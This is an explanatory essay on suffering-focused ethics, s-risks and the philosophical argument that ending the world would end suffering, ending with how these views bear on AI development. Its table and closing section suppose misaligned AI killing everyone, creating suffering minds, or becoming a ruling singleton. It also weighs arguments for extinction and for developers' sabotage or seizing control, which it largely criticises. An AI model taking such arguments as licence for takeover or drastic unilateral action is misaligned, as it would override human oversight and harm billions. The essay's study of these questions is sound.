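# Suffering-Focused Ethics, S-Risk and Extreme Actions by AI Developers

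## Suffering-focused ethics, s-risk and extinction

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that give top priority to reducing suffering. Some of these views are old. Shantideva, an eighth-century Buddhist philosopher, taught that one should work to dispel everyone's pain. In modern Western philosophy the best-known such view is negative utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one that minimises total suffering and that happiness counts for little or nothing. The idea goes back mainly to remarks by Karl Popper in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), where he proposed "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all" as a more modest aim than the greatest happiness. R. N. Smart named the idea in 1958, in a short reply attacking it. Popper answered that he had only meant a rule of thumb for public policy.

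Since the early 2010s, some people with suffering-focused views have turned their attention to the far future. They fear that advanced AI could help cause suffering on an astronomical scale, a danger they call a suffering risk, or s-risk. Could this fear lead someone who builds AI to commit sabotage, seize control, or accept human extinction as the lesser evil? The answer depends a good deal on which suffering-focused view the person holds. Knutsson and Vinding, two proponents who wrote an introduction to the subject in 2024, say that views can be suffering-focused to different degrees, with no sharp cutoff.

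### How much suffering can happiness outweigh?

Write H for all the happiness in an outcome and S for all the suffering. Total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of welfare across all sentient beings, rank outcomes by H − S. The philosopher Toby Ord, a critic of negative utilitarianism, sorted its versions by how far they depart from that formula (Ord, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, 2013):

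- Absolute: only S counts, and less is better.
- Lexical: S comes first, and H can only break ties, so no happiness outweighs even a pinprick.
- Lexical threshold: happiness can outweigh minor suffering, but there is some amount of suffering that no happiness can outweigh.
- Weak, or weighted: both count in one sum, but suffering counts for more, as in H − kS with k greater than 1.

The absolute version is the easiest to attack. Ord imagines a joyful world without suffering that is about to lose nearly all its joy. Its people would still never suffer, but they would have only muzak and potatoes to enjoy. An absolute negative utilitarian has no reason to prevent this loss. The lexical version does give a reason to prevent it, but faces a different objection. If someone in the same utopia were about to prick a thumb on a rose thorn, the theory implies that everyone should give up their joy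 to prevent it.

Ord's objection to the weighted version, which counts suffering k times as much as happiness, concerns the units. If one unit of suffering is defined as the amount that matters morally as much as one unit of happiness, then k equals 1 by definition and the view becomes total utilitarianism. The units must therefore measure how much happiness and suffering contribute to a person's own wellbeing. But suppose everyone would gladly accept 5 units of suffering to gain 10 units of happiness. If k is 10, the trade scores 10 − 50 = −40, so the theory forbids it even though it makes everyone better off.

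The threshold version matters most for what follows, because it is the most defensible view on which some suffering is beyond compensation. Mogensen (2022) states it precisely in *The weight of suffering*: for any existing population X and any number of additional wonderful lives Y, there is a kind of tortured life so bad that X alone is better than X plus Y plus one such life. Mogensen does not endorse the view, but he shows that it follows from premises that many people accept.

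One premise is that some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that fall just short of being worth living. The other is that enough lives not worth living can always outweigh any added good lives. Mogensen also assumes that one can rank any two populations, that the ranking is transitive, and that it does not change when one adds the same unaffected people to both sides. The proof then takes a few steps:

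1. A single tortured life must be worse than any number of barely bad lives. If it were no worse than k of them, then m tortured lives would be no worse than m × k of them, for every m, which contradicts the first premise.
2. By the second premise, adding the wonderful lives Y together with enough barely bad lives makes X worse.
3. Swap all those barely bad lives for one tortured life and, by step 1, the result is worse still. So X plus Y plus one tortured life is worse than X.

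Ord's main argument against thresholds is that they need a sudden jump. One can rank pains from agony down to a pinprick, each barely distinguishable from the next. If every step makes things only finitely worse, agony is only finitely worse than a pinprick, and enough happiness can outweigh it. A defender has to say which step is more than finitely worse, and any answer looks arbitrary. Ord concedes that this problem is less serious than the trouble facing the absolute and lexical versions. His complaint about trades that benefit everyone has little force against Mogensen's formulation, because Mogensen compares whole lifetimes, and whatever a person gains by accepting some pain for more pleasure already counts towards the level of that person's life. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"*, Vinding disputes much of the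 rest of Ord's case and accuses him of misleading claims about the theory and Popper.

Mogensen also points out that his threshold view only ranks outcomes, so someone who accepts it can still hold that killing is wrong. The view guides action only when combined with the premise that one must always bring about the best available outcome. The world destruction argument, the objection that negative utilitarians would have a duty to end all life painlessly, depends on that premise.

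### Views with rights and duties

Many suffering-focused views do not include the premise. Knutsson and Vinding describe some that combine a central duty to minimise suffering with other duties and rights, which protect people's lives and autonomy. In *Suffering and Moral Responsibility* (1999), Mayerfeld argues that the duty to relieve suffering is far stronger than most people acknowledge, but that other duties can override it. Other authors start from compassion as a virtue, or give suffering priority only in politics.

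Such views differ in how firmly they rule out killing. In 1979, the Swedish philosopher Ragnar Ohlsson proposed an absolute ban on benefiting people with acceptable lives when this results in someone else's death, unbearable suffering or degradation. This forbids killing for the sake of a glorious future, but it does not obviously forbid killing to spare others from unbearable suffering. Seana Shiffrin defends a right against harm without consent, which the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Many Roads Lead to Prioritizing Suffering Reduction* presents as a route to suffering-focused ethics that needs no utilitarian premises. Yet the right has an exception for harm that is necessary to prevent a greater harm, and a person convinced that astronomical suffering is coming might try to use that exception to justify a great deal of harm. A right to life without such an exception would rule out this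 justification for killing.

Even a strict negative utilitarian need not favour a particular person's death. Someone who does a lot to relieve others' suffering reduces total suffering by staying alive. Some suffering-focused thinkers also count frustrated preferences as bad, and on their view death harms anyone who wants to live.

### Defining s-risk

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, defines s-risks as risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts. The Center is a research group that works mainly on such risks. In a 2017 talk that the Center published as *S-risks*, Max Daniel gave a fixed point of comparison, describing severe suffering on a cosmic scale that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far.

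Measuring s-risks against the suffering in Earth's history could count some mostly happy futures as s-risks. A civilisation spread across a galaxy would be so populous that ordinary illness and grief could exceed that total, even if nearly everyone in it were delighted to be alive. Calling that future an s-risk suggests that somebody ought to prevent it. Althaus and Gloor's current text therefore uses a stricter test, under which "significant" means significant relative to expected future suffering. Expected suffering is an average over possible futures, weighted by probability, and it includes only suffering that people's actions could affect. An event that adds a trillionth to the expected total is not an s-risk under this test, no matter how many beings it hurts.

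### S-risk and extinction

Existential risk is an older and better-known concept than s-risk. Nick Bostrom defined it in 2002 as the risk of an outcome that would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential." Extinction is one such outcome, but Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that people who study these risks worry at least as much about similarly bad outcomes that leave humans alive. Whether humans go extinct and whether astronomical suffering occurs are separate questions, and all four combinations are possible. In the examples below, a misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its makers did not intend.

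| | No astronomical suffering | Astronomical suffering |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans die out** | A misaligned AI kills everyone and creates no minds that can suffer. | A misaligned AI kills everyone, then fills space with worker programs that suffer. |
| **Humans survive** | A misaligned AI keeps humans as "pets", comfortable but with no say over their future. | Humans settle many planets and take wildlife with them, along with its hunger, disease and predation. |

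The "pets" example comes from the Alignment Forum's *Risks of astronomical suffering (s-risks)*. It is an existential catastrophe without extinction, but it shares a cell with the best futures people hope for, so the cells are not ordered from good to bad. From a suffering-focused standpoint, the right-hand column is the alarming one in both rows.

"Extinction" is ambiguous. *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering* (Knutsson, 2025) distinguishes the act of making a species extinct, the process of dying out and the condition of being extinct. Someone can think that an empty planet is no misfortune and still regard killing eight billion people as a disaster for each of them. A person who says in a survey or on a podcast that extinction would not be so bad may mean only the condition.

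Althaus and Gloor use a numerical example to distinguish s-risk from existential risk. In a future with 10^35 happy individuals, an event adds 10^25 unhappy ones. They count this as an s-risk because the unhappy population is more than a quadrillion times the number of people alive today. They don't count it as an existential risk because there are still ten billion happy individuals for each unhappy one. If an unhappy life is as bad as a happy life is good, the total utilitarian's sum drops by one part in ten billion. If misery is weighted a million times more heavily than happiness, the loss is still only 0.01%. In a footnote, they accept that potential has been wasted in one weak sense, since things would be better still if the 10^25 were happy too.

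A weighted negative utilitarian assigns the future in this example a positive value as long as k is below ten billion. For someone with a lexical threshold, the size of k is irrelevant. If even one of the unhappy lives falls below the threshold, this future is worse than no future, despite the 10^35 happy lives. People who agree on all the facts about this future can therefore still disagree about whether it is desirable.

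The example fits the stricter definition of s-risk less well than claimed. If an average happy person spends a quarter of a second of an eighty-year life in misery as bad as that of the unhappy beings, the total across 10^35 people equals the misery of 10^25 beings over eighty years each. If the happy lives contain more than a tiny amount of pain, and anyone could reduce it, the added suffering may therefore be small relative to what one should have expected. Under the definition with a fixed yardstick, the event is an s-risk without this calculation.

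Sources disagree about whether s-risks are a subclass of existential risks, and the dispute is about the meaning of "potential". LessWrong's *Risks of astronomical suffering (s-risks)* counts them as existential risks under Bostrom's original definition because they permanently and drastically curtail the potential of intelligent life. The Alignment Forum's page makes this claim only about many s-risks. Daniel's talk introduced s-risks as the worst subclass of existential risk, but a passage revised in 2019 admits an exception. If a universe contained one quarter suffering and three quarters happiness, someone who thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering could regard humanity's potential as fulfilled. On that view, the outcome would be an s-risk but not an existential risk. *Are existential risks just about humanity* takes "potential" to mean the potential to bring about or protect whatever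 turns out to be of value, including the welfare of other beings. This reading counts more s-risks as existential risks, but it doesn't settle how much suffering is too much.

The label matters because only some of the work that reduces one kind of risk also reduces the other. A disaster shelter, for example, makes survival more likely but doesn't make the future more humane, and Althaus and Gloor think that a civilisation rebuilt from one might have worse values than the present one. They use the term "exchange rate" for the amount of happiness that a person thinks can make up for a given amount of suffering. By that person's values, preventing extinction is good only if the expected ratio of future happiness to suffering exceeds that rate. Some prominent members of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, privately put the ratio at a million to one.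 Althaus and Gloor find that far too confident, although they too expect more happiness than suffering if the two are weighed equally.

### Three ways an s-risk could arise

*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) sorts s-risks by their cause. Incidental s-risks are by-products of someone efficiently pursuing another goal without caring enough about the suffering involved, as when an AI runs vast numbers of simulations containing minds that can suffer. Agential s-risks come from an agent who wants to do harm, out of sadism, hatred or revenge, or who threatens harm to win a conflict. Natural s-risks can arise without a powerful agent. Wild animals suffering on many planets would be an example.

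Factory farming is often used to illustrate incidental s-risks, because farmers do not keep animals in misery for its own sake. Farmers slaughter about 70 billion land animals a year, according to DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* (2023). Even so, factory farming is not itself an s-risk, because Baumann reserves the term for suffering several orders of magnitude beyond today's total. Baumann considers natural s-risks the least worrying, since nobody has observed alien life and no new natural source of suffering seems likely to appear. Some incidental s-risks could come from a near miss, an attempt to give AI human values that almost succeeds.

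Several of these scenarios could happen only if software can suffer. Daniel notes that artificial sentience is possible in principle according to most contemporary views in the philosophy of mind, but this does not show that anyone will build it.

### Why other people want s-risks prevented

People who are not suffering-focused can also dread such outcomes. Total utilitarians subtract suffering from happiness, so a future dominated by suffering would have a hugely negative total. Others accept the Asymmetry, the view that creating a miserable life is bad while creating a happy one is at best neutral. This gives them reason to prevent s-risks without ranking suffering above the happiness of existing people. T. M. Scanlon, who bases morality on principles that nobody could reasonably reject, holds that the pleasure of millions watching the World Cup cannot justify leaving one man in agony in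 the transmitter room.

Moral uncertainty is another reason to prioritise preventing severe suffering. A person unsure which moral theory is right may favour aims that nearly all of them support, and DiGiovanni argues that preventing severe suffering is among the safest of these, because moral views disagree much more about what is good. A counterargument is that the same uncertainty favours keeping humanity alive, so that later generations can work out what matters. DiGiovanni replies that futures with s-risks tend to be ones in which human values no longer determine what happens.

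People can agree that s-risks are bad without making them their first priority. DiGiovanni thinks the worst s-risks are much less likely than human extinction, which gives people who are optimistic about the future good reason to work on preventing extinction first. Daniel argued that s-risks in general are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI. Neither gives a probability. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that does not hold a suffering-focused view, sometimes recommends working on s-risks. It says this work has fewer high-impact openings than its top priorities do, and that fewer than 50 people worldwide are doing it.

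The overlap also lets suffering-focused people cooperate with people who have other priorities. Knutsson recommends measures such as preventing the most dangerous wars and improving political institutions, which reduce the risk of severe suffering and also serve the goals of people who care about survival or flourishing. Althaus and Gloor go further and urge everyone working on s-risks to compromise with those who want humanity to have a cosmic future.

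### What counts as extreme action

An extreme action here means an act that someone imposes on others without their consent, for the sake of a larger goal, and that either is irreversible or breaks a strong moral or legal norm. Deliberately causing human extinction is the most extreme example. Sabotaging a laboratory's work or using an AI system to seize control of a government would also qualify.

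Public resignation, criticism and lobbying do not count as extreme actions, however dramatic the language. An engineer who resigns withdraws only their own labour, critics leave their audience free to disagree, and legislators can turn a lobbyist down or repeal the law later. Believing that an empty universe would be better than this one does not by itself count either.

Putting people at risk without their consent is not always wrong, since people do it to one another all the time. Knutsson's example is rushing a badly injured person to hospital, which slightly endangers pedestrians who never agreed to it and still seems right. He finds it much harder to justify a risk of great harm when the decision-makers stand to benefit and the people in danger have no say, or when the aim is a pure benefit that relieves nobody's distress. These concerns also apply to people whose aim is not to reduce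 suffering. A group that began irreversibly settling space over everyone else's objections, in order to fill it with happy people, would also be taking extreme action.

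## The argument that ending the world would end suffering

Karl Popper wrote in *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, in a passage that Ord quotes, that "human suffering makes a direct moral appeal, namely, the appeal for help". He saw no similar call to make a man happier who is doing well anyway, and he denied that one man's pleasure can outweigh another man's pain. Popper did not discuss killing in the passage, but in 1958 R. N. Smart argued that anyone who took the principle seriously would have to approve of killing everyone. Philosophers have used Smart's argument against negative utilitarianism ever since. *The world destruction argument* (Knutsson, 2019) traces it back to 1955, when the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius raised the same problem against his own theory.

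### Smart's benevolent world-exploder

Smart, in *Negative Utilitarianism*, imagines a ruler who controls a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Set out step by step, his argument is this:

1. The right act is whichever available act leaves the least suffering.
2. If the ruler leaves the weapon alone, the people now alive will suffer at least a little before they die.
3. If the ruler uses it, nobody suffers, either in dying or afterwards.
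4. So the ruler has a duty to use it.
5. Using it would be wicked.
6. So the principle in step 1 is unacceptable.

Step 3 needs a small correction, because Smart's weapon kills only humans and negative utilitarians also count the suffering of animals, which would go on. In other versions of the argument, the weapon therefore kills all sentient life. The argument does not depend on whether anyone could do this in practice, because it concerns what the theory implies if someone could.

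Smart supports step 5 by pointing to the happiness in many of the lives that the weapon would destroy, rather than to anyone's right to live. He then argues that, when negative utilitarian standards are applied to single deaths, a painless murder benefits the victim, mourners have no good reason to grieve, and the state could keep order by issuing licences to kill.

Popper had listed two other principles beside the reduction of suffering, which were to tolerate the tolerant and to resist tyranny. A ruler who blows up the world presumably violates both. Smart replies that these principles matter only because intolerance and tyranny cause misery in the long run, which they could not do once everyone was dead. This assumes that tyranny is wrong only because of its effects, and Popper did not have to accept that. Smart's brother, J. J. C. Smart, had used the world destruction argument himself,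 but in *Negative utilitarianism* (1989) he thought that a charitable reader should not take Popper to be a negative utilitarian in his brother's sense. Ord and Vinding agree that Popper was not one, but they disagree about how strong a principle he intended. Ord takes it as a rule of thumb for policy. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's reply to Ord, Vinding quotes Popper calling the three principles "the most important principles of humanitarian and equalitarian ethics", which sounds like more than a rule of thumb.

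How far the argument reaches depends on how a view weighs happiness (H) against suffering (S). An empty world contains none of either, so each view ranks painless destruction above continued life under a different condition:

| View | An empty world is better if the future would contain |
|---|---|
| Absolute or lexical negative utilitarianism | any suffering at all |
| Lexical threshold | even one life below the threshold, or simply more suffering than happiness |
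| Weighted, H − kS | suffering greater than H/k |
| Total utilitarianism | suffering greater than H |

The first condition is certain to hold, and the second very probably does. The third depends on k, and the last depends on how the future goes. But the table only ranks outcomes. People who hold that other duties limit the duty to relieve suffering, as Mayerfeld does, reject step 1, so Smart's argument does not apply to them, wherever they fall in the table.

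### Killing everyone and replacing them

Many of the philosophers who use Smart's argument prefer total utilitarianism. Knutsson replies that they are not entitled to use it, because their own theory has similar implications. Total utilitarians care about the sum of well-being, regardless of whose it is. Suppose someone could kill everyone on Earth and replace them with genetically modified beings, brains in vats or sentient machines that would have slightly more well-being in total. A total utilitarian has to say that this would be right. It would also be right to kill the inhabitants of a paradise without any suffering if an even happier population would replace them. And if the future looked bad enough on balance, killing everyone would be right even without replacing them.

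Suppose that life on Earth has 100 units of happiness and 40 of suffering ahead of it, and that killing everyone would allow a replacement population with 300 and 100. A total utilitarian would favour the killing because it raises happiness minus suffering from 60 to 200. A negative utilitarian, who looks only at suffering, would leave everyone alive because replacement raises it from 40 to 100. But if an empty world were also an option, the negative utilitarian would choose it over both because it contains no suffering.

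Dale Jamieson described the replacement problem in 1984. Knutsson says that hardly anyone in the academic literature has mentioned it since, while Smart's argument still comes up. Critics are not the only people who raise the idea of replacement. The Swedish utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö has written warmly of humans giving way to wiser and happier successors, including "a blissful robot" behind each twinkling light in the sky. Knutsson adds that Tännsjö may have meant something peaceful and gradual, and knows of no passage in which Tännsjö favours killing.

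Total utilitarians might defend their theory by saying that it calls for killing everyone in fewer situations than negative utilitarianism does. Knutsson objects that nobody has explained how to count situations. But no counting is needed if the only choice is between painless destruction and letting life go on. Total utilitarians must then destroy the world when S is greater than H, and negative utilitarians must do so when S is greater than zero. Negative utilitarianism therefore requires destruction in every case where total utilitarianism does, and in others too. This makes it the more dangerous theory when held by someone who has only the weapon. If that person can also create new beings, neither theory's set of cases contains the other's, and Knutsson's objection stands.

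Knutsson also argues that killing to prevent something terrible is less objectionable than killing to create something good. He compares it to putting down an injured animal, to a police officer shooting someone who is about to kill, and to killing in a war to stop more violence. These comparisons don't help much, because the police officer shoots an attacker and the injured animal is itself in pain. Smart's ruler kills billions of people who are attacking nobody, many of whom would like to go on living, partly to spare them minor pains such as toothache.

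Knutsson himself thinks that positive well-being does not exist. When he examines his experiences carefully, he finds nothing above neutral, and even after major accomplishments he has mainly felt relief. If he is right, H is always zero and H − S is just −S, so total and negative utilitarianism are the same theory and parity holds trivially. People who think they have good experiences will not be persuaded. Knutsson concedes that the disagreement rests on fundamental judgements, and he is unsure what more one can say about them.

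He guesses that opportunities to kill without replacement are about as likely to arise as opportunities to kill and replace, partly because of AI, though he doesn't claim to settle this. Advanced AI is one of the more feasible causes of extinction, but an AI that killed everyone might also expand into space and create vastly more sentient beings. This risk gives negative utilitarians a reason not to use such an AI as a weapon. Total utilitarians also have reason to be careful, because a failure could forfeit an enormous amount of well-being or fill space with suffering.

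Another standard utilitarian defence, developed by R. M. Hare, is that people usually do more good by following firm moral rules than by calculating, so a good utilitarian will cultivate a character that could never kill everyone. Knutsson gives three reasons why this defence fails for both theories. First, the act would still be right by each theory's own standard, even if a person of good character would not perform it. Second, the best character may differ from person to person, and a president, dictator or corporate leader might do the most good by being prepared to kill in special circumstances. Third, if utilitarians should ever calculate, they should do so when the stakes are this high.

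Whether total and negative utilitarianism are equally open to the objection depends on why destroying the world would be wicked. If it would be wicked because it would kill people who have a right to live, neither theory can explain this, since neither includes such a right, and Knutsson has shown that switching between them doesn't add one. If it would be wicked because happiness would be lost, which is the reason Smart gave, only total utilitarianism can explain it. Knutsson limits his claim to the objection about killing, and he is largely right about that.

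### Ord's case and the published answer

Ord repeats Smart's objection and adds some about more familiar situations. Many negative utilitarians believe that the average human life is bad on balance. If they are right, it would be good, other things being equal, if one's mother died. Her family's grief might outweigh this, but Ord doubts it, since she would escape grief of her own and her relatives would mourn her eventually anyway. By the same reasoning, the best health care system would typically be the one that saves the fewest lives.

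In its reply, the Center for Reducing Suffering makes two points about world destruction. The first is that classical utilitarianism, which gives happiness and suffering equal weight, has theoretical implications that are arguably worse. It implies that creating any amount of extreme suffering is a net benefit if it makes enough very happy people even happier. The second is a response to Ord, who says he objects only to negative utilitarianism's asymmetry between suffering and happiness, not to its utilitarian part. Vinding answers that the asymmetry doesn't imply that anyone should destroy anything, and that people have often combined it with values that forbid destruction. This is a good point against Ord, because the utilitarian part, which he doesn't dispute, is what turns a ranking of outcomes into a duty.

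In Ord's thought experiment, the people of a ruined utopia lose nearly all their joy but never suffer. Vinding replies that the story exploits a bias towards the status quo. If we start with no world and choose between creating blissful beings and creating untroubled ones, he argues, choosing the untroubled ones no longer looks crazy. That may well be true, but the same reasoning doesn't help justify destroying the world, because an empty universe has no one in it to kill. When the question is whether to kill people who are already alive, the fact that they are alive is a relevant consideration and not a bias to correct for.

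Vinding also rejects Ord's claim that a threshold requires some pain, in the chain from agony down to a pinprick, to be infinitely worse than the next. He replies that Ord assumes that real numbers can represent the badness of every pain and that these numbers add up. Someone with a lexical view denies this, and can say that no number of pinpricks is as bad as a certain agony without calling anything "infinitely worse". But this answers only part of Ord's objection. If, at every step down the chain, enough of the milder pain were at least as bad as any given amount of the stronger one, then enough pinpricks would be at least as bad as the agony. So on a lexical view this must fail at some step, either because the stronger pain is worse than any number of the milder ones or because the two cannot be compared. Vinding can accept that there is such a step without saying which it is, but Ord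 finds it hard to believe that one exists.

### Extinction and the threshold

Thresholds are harder to dismiss because Mogensen has shown that plausible principles lead to them. Mogensen regards the apparent implication about extinction as surely the greatest drawback of accepting a threshold. Somebody, some day, will almost certainly have a life below it, so on the threshold view it would be better if nobody were ever born again.

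Mogensen gives two reasons why this is less damaging than Smart's objection to strict negative utilitarianism. First, a defender can set the threshold so low that it is doubtful anyone will ever live a life that bad, although Mogensen concedes that this may be only a theoretical curiosity. Second, the threshold view only ranks outcomes, so it is compatible with strong reasons to preserve humanity that don't depend on how much happiness or suffering humanity contains.

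Some philosophers also find a threshold plausible on its own, and they usually cite stories like Ursula Le Guin's "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas." The happiness of Le Guin's city depends on the misery of one child in a filthy cellar, and a few citizens leave when they learn of it. Mogensen suspects that readers admire them because it is wrong to use a child that way. He changes the story so that the child lives in a far-off country and the city's happiness doesn't depend on her suffering, though saving her would still destroy that happiness. In this version, he no longer feels that her suffering outweighs the city's happiness. If he is right, the story supports a limit on how people may treat one another rather than a view about which world is better.

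Someone who wants to avoid the threshold has to give up one of the proof's assumptions. Mogensen works through them:

- **Deny that one can rank every pair of populations.** This leaves a weaker conclusion, that some number of tortured lives outweighs any amount of happiness. Take ten billion as the number. One estimate puts the expected number of future people at 10^28, so a chance of one in 10^18 that any given person has a tortured life is enough to reach it.
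- **Accept the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion.** On this view, a large enough number of lives that are almost worth living is worse than ten billion long lives of unbroken agony. Total utilitarians already accept this. Many others find it very hard to believe.
- **Deny that enough bad lives always outweigh the good ones.** One can then hold that some lives are so good that they make up for any number of lives that are only slightly bad.

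Mogensen illustrates the last option with a theory that gives each life two numbers. The first measures deep matters such as autonomy and meaning, and the second measures minor pleasures and pains. The second total counts only when the first totals tie. One excellent life at (1, 0) and n slightly bad lives at (0, −1) add up to (1, −n), which is better than nothing however large n is. If a tortured life scores −1 on the first number, two excellent lives outweigh it, so the theory implies no threshold and no case for extinction. The drawback is that no amount of minor misery can outweigh one excellent life. If the nearly nine billion chickens that American farmers raised for meat in 2007 had lives only slightly worse than nothing, neither their suffering nor that of any larger number of such chickens could outweigh the value of the very best human lives.

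The philosopher Roger Crisp presented the threshold idea to a general audience in the *New Statesman* in 2021. He asks whether you should deflect an asteroid that is about to wipe out all life on Earth. To judge an outcome, he uses a test from the Harvard philosopher C. I. Lewis, which is to imagine living through every experience in it. Crisp would decline to live through all the pleasure and pain that will ever occur if life continues. He then narrows the question to whether any amount of later happiness could make up for an hour of torture by electric shock, and thinks it not unreasonable to hold that none could. If so, the best outcome would be to let the asteroid hit.

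Crisp claims only that extinction might be good, and that the question deserves much more attention than philosophers have given it. His example also involves letting an asteroid hit, and many people think that failing to prevent a death is less serious than killing. A reader whom Crisp persuades about the asteroid could therefore still think it would be wrong for Smart's ruler to destroy humanity. Lewis's test is limited too, because it puts all the world's experiences into one life, which whoever imagines it can turn down, whereas in the asteroid case one person would be turning down the future for everyone else.

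### From a better outcome to a permitted act

Crisp quotes the philosopher Bernard Williams as saying that if people had an adequate idea of the suffering in the world and were guided by it, "surely we would annihilate the planet, if we could." That sentence goes from value to action very quickly. With the missing steps filled in, the reasoning is:

1. If life goes on, there will be suffering that no happiness can make up for.
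2. So an empty world would be better than a world in which life goes on.
3. A person may do whatever brings about the best available outcome.
4. This act would bring about the empty world, and no available act would do better.
5. So this person may do it.

Most of the debate about negative utilitarianism concerns steps 1 and 2. Step 3 turns the judgement into permission to act, and it does not mention suffering. Replacing "may" with "must" in that step would make acting a duty. Total utilitarians also accept step 3, which is why Knutsson could turn Smart's argument against them. Step 4 is a factual claim that would be very hard to establish in any real case.

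People who disagree about step 2 can still all reject step 3. In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, because killing the last 1% would also eliminate humanity's whole future. Others think extinction is bad only because of the suffering and death it involves, so the last 1% of deaths are about as bad as any other 1%. David Benatar, who argues that coming into existence is always a harm, thinks an empty world would be better than this one. But he accepts extinction only if it happens through people choosing not to have children, and rejects bringing it about by killing. All three positions are compatible with the view that killing eight billion people would be a terrible wrong.

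### Building autonomy into the theory

One way to stop the argument is to change what negative utilitarians minimise. *Exit Duty Generator* (Häyry, 2023) replaces suffering with the frustration of two basic needs, the need not to suffer and the need to run one's own life. Neither need matters more. When meeting one party's needs would frustrate another's, a "deferral clause" suspends the calculation and calls for a fuller ethical analysis.

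Häyry tests the theory by imagining a Big Red Button that would make humankind vanish instantly. Under ordinary negative utilitarianism, anyone who could press it would have a duty to do so. Häyry argues that nobody has this duty because humankind has chosen to go on living and accepts the frustration that comes with it. In his view, people who disagree may end their own lives but not anyone else's. He thinks it would be rational, but not a duty, for everyone to die out if they all voluntarily decided to. He is less sure about animals, but since they generally try to stay alive, he thinks it safer to treat them as having a will to survive than to make them extinct for their own good.

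Adding loss of autonomy to the list of things to minimise is not enough to rule out pressing the button. Pressing it would override the wishes of eight billion people once, but it would also prevent every later case in which someone loses control of their own life, and over a long future there could be far more of those. Minimising the total might therefore still favour pressing it. Häyry blocks this conclusion in two ways that have little to do with minimising. He treats humankind as a single agent that can accept its own suffering, and he includes the deferral clause, which he acknowledges is a rule from outside standard utilitarianism.

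The first of these is weak, because future people have not accepted anything and some of them will suffer terribly. Häyry does count future people when he discusses having children. He concludes that would-be parents have a strong duty, subject to further analysis, not to reproduce, because doing so would meet their own need but bring their children pain, anguish and thwarted autonomy. If the unborn count there, it is hard to see why humankind's acceptance should decide whether to press the button. Counting them would produce a conflict of needs, and the clause would then defer the case to the fuller analysis. The theory would no longer require anyone to press the button, but a prohibition would have to come from that analysis.

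### Risk, consent and rights

Knutsson's 2019 paper defended negative utilitarianism against a particular objection, but his later paper, *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (Knutsson 2025), applies no general theory. It starts from the idea that putting someone at risk always needs a justification, and that greater benefits to others are not enough to justify exposing a person to a risk of extreme suffering without their consent.

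Knutsson is as untroubled by a lifeless planet as any negative utilitarian. He says it is not a disaster and nobody needs to do anything about it. Yet he would treat extinction through involuntary death roughly like any other mass killing, as billions of personal disasters. In his view, ten billion deaths are worse than ten million only because more people die, and extinction adds no separate moral concern. He therefore accepts something close to step 2 but does not support step 3.

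Knutsson directs most of his criticism at people who want a large future. If a plan to settle space and fill it with happy beings went badly, the people who suffered would not be the ones who would have flourished had it gone well. The planners would be exposing some people to extreme harm for the sake of others who might never exist. Knutsson argues that preventing s-risks avoids this problem because it doesn't endanger anyone for a benefit that relieves nobody's distress. That is true of the measures he recommends, such as helping the victims of aggressive wars in ways that discourage future ones, but it would not be true of killing people to prevent s-risks. The killer would have a less frivolous aim than a space settler, but would still impose the greatest possible harm on people who had no say.

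Some ethicists of risk hold that each person has a right not to be put in danger by others, but that other considerations can override it. Knutsson calls this view reasonable but chooses not to rely on it. Rights of this kind protect people well in ordinary life but poorly when astronomical numbers of victims are at stake. Suppose that the right to live gives way only when killing one person would spare at least a million others from torment. The rights of all eight billion people alive today would then give way only if killing them would spare at least 8 × 10^15 others. In the example that Althaus and Gloor used to define s-risk, an event creates 10^25 unhappy individuals. Someone who counted expected victims would find the threshold met even if the killing had only a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing that event.

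Requiring actual consent rules out ending the world more reliably, because nobody could obtain the agreement of eight billion people, and a guess about what they would say if they knew the facts is not agreement. A right not to be killed that had no exceptions would rule it out too, whatever the numbers. But such a right would also forbid killing one innocent person to spare 10^25 others from agony, and many people who are appalled by Smart's ruler would hesitate to accept that.

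## How s-risk changes decisions about building AI

Unlike Smart's ruler, people who build AI aren't choosing between a world that carries on and an empty one. An AI that killed everyone could go on to create more suffering, while one that worked as its makers hoped might end a great deal of suffering that nobody can end today. So a developer who fears s-risks still has to work out whether that fear is a reason to build advanced AI, delay it, or build it differently.

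### Superintelligence as cause and cure

*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) argues that superintelligent AI, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything, could cause astronomical suffering but could also prevent it.

Sotala and Gloor begin with futures that could go badly without a superintelligence in charge, mostly because of competition. Suppose that digital copies of human brains do most of the world's work, and that anxious copies turn out to be more productive than contented ones. Employers who insisted on contented workers would lose out to those who didn't, and the economy would fill with anxious minds even if almost everyone regretted it. Better technology could also let sadists hurt victims who never die, or play in game worlds full of sentient characters who exist only to be hurt. A superintelligence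 could stop all this if it became what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single agency that makes decisions at the highest level. Sotala and Gloor think other routes to a singleton, such as a world government, are unlikely any time soon.

Sotala and Gloor also report some reasons for optimism. One is that people who cause suffering are mostly lazy rather than cruel, so cheap meat grown from cells could end factory farming without anyone becoming kinder. Another comes from Carl Shulman, who argued that if civilisations used some of their resources to produce as much pleasure or suffering as physics allows, even a slight lean towards benevolence would leave more pleasure than suffering overall. Sotala and Gloor agree that this makes a mostly miserable future less likely. But the technology for producing such extremes would also let a civilisation deliberately create intense suffering to extort others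 who care about it, so the amount of suffering could still be astronomical.

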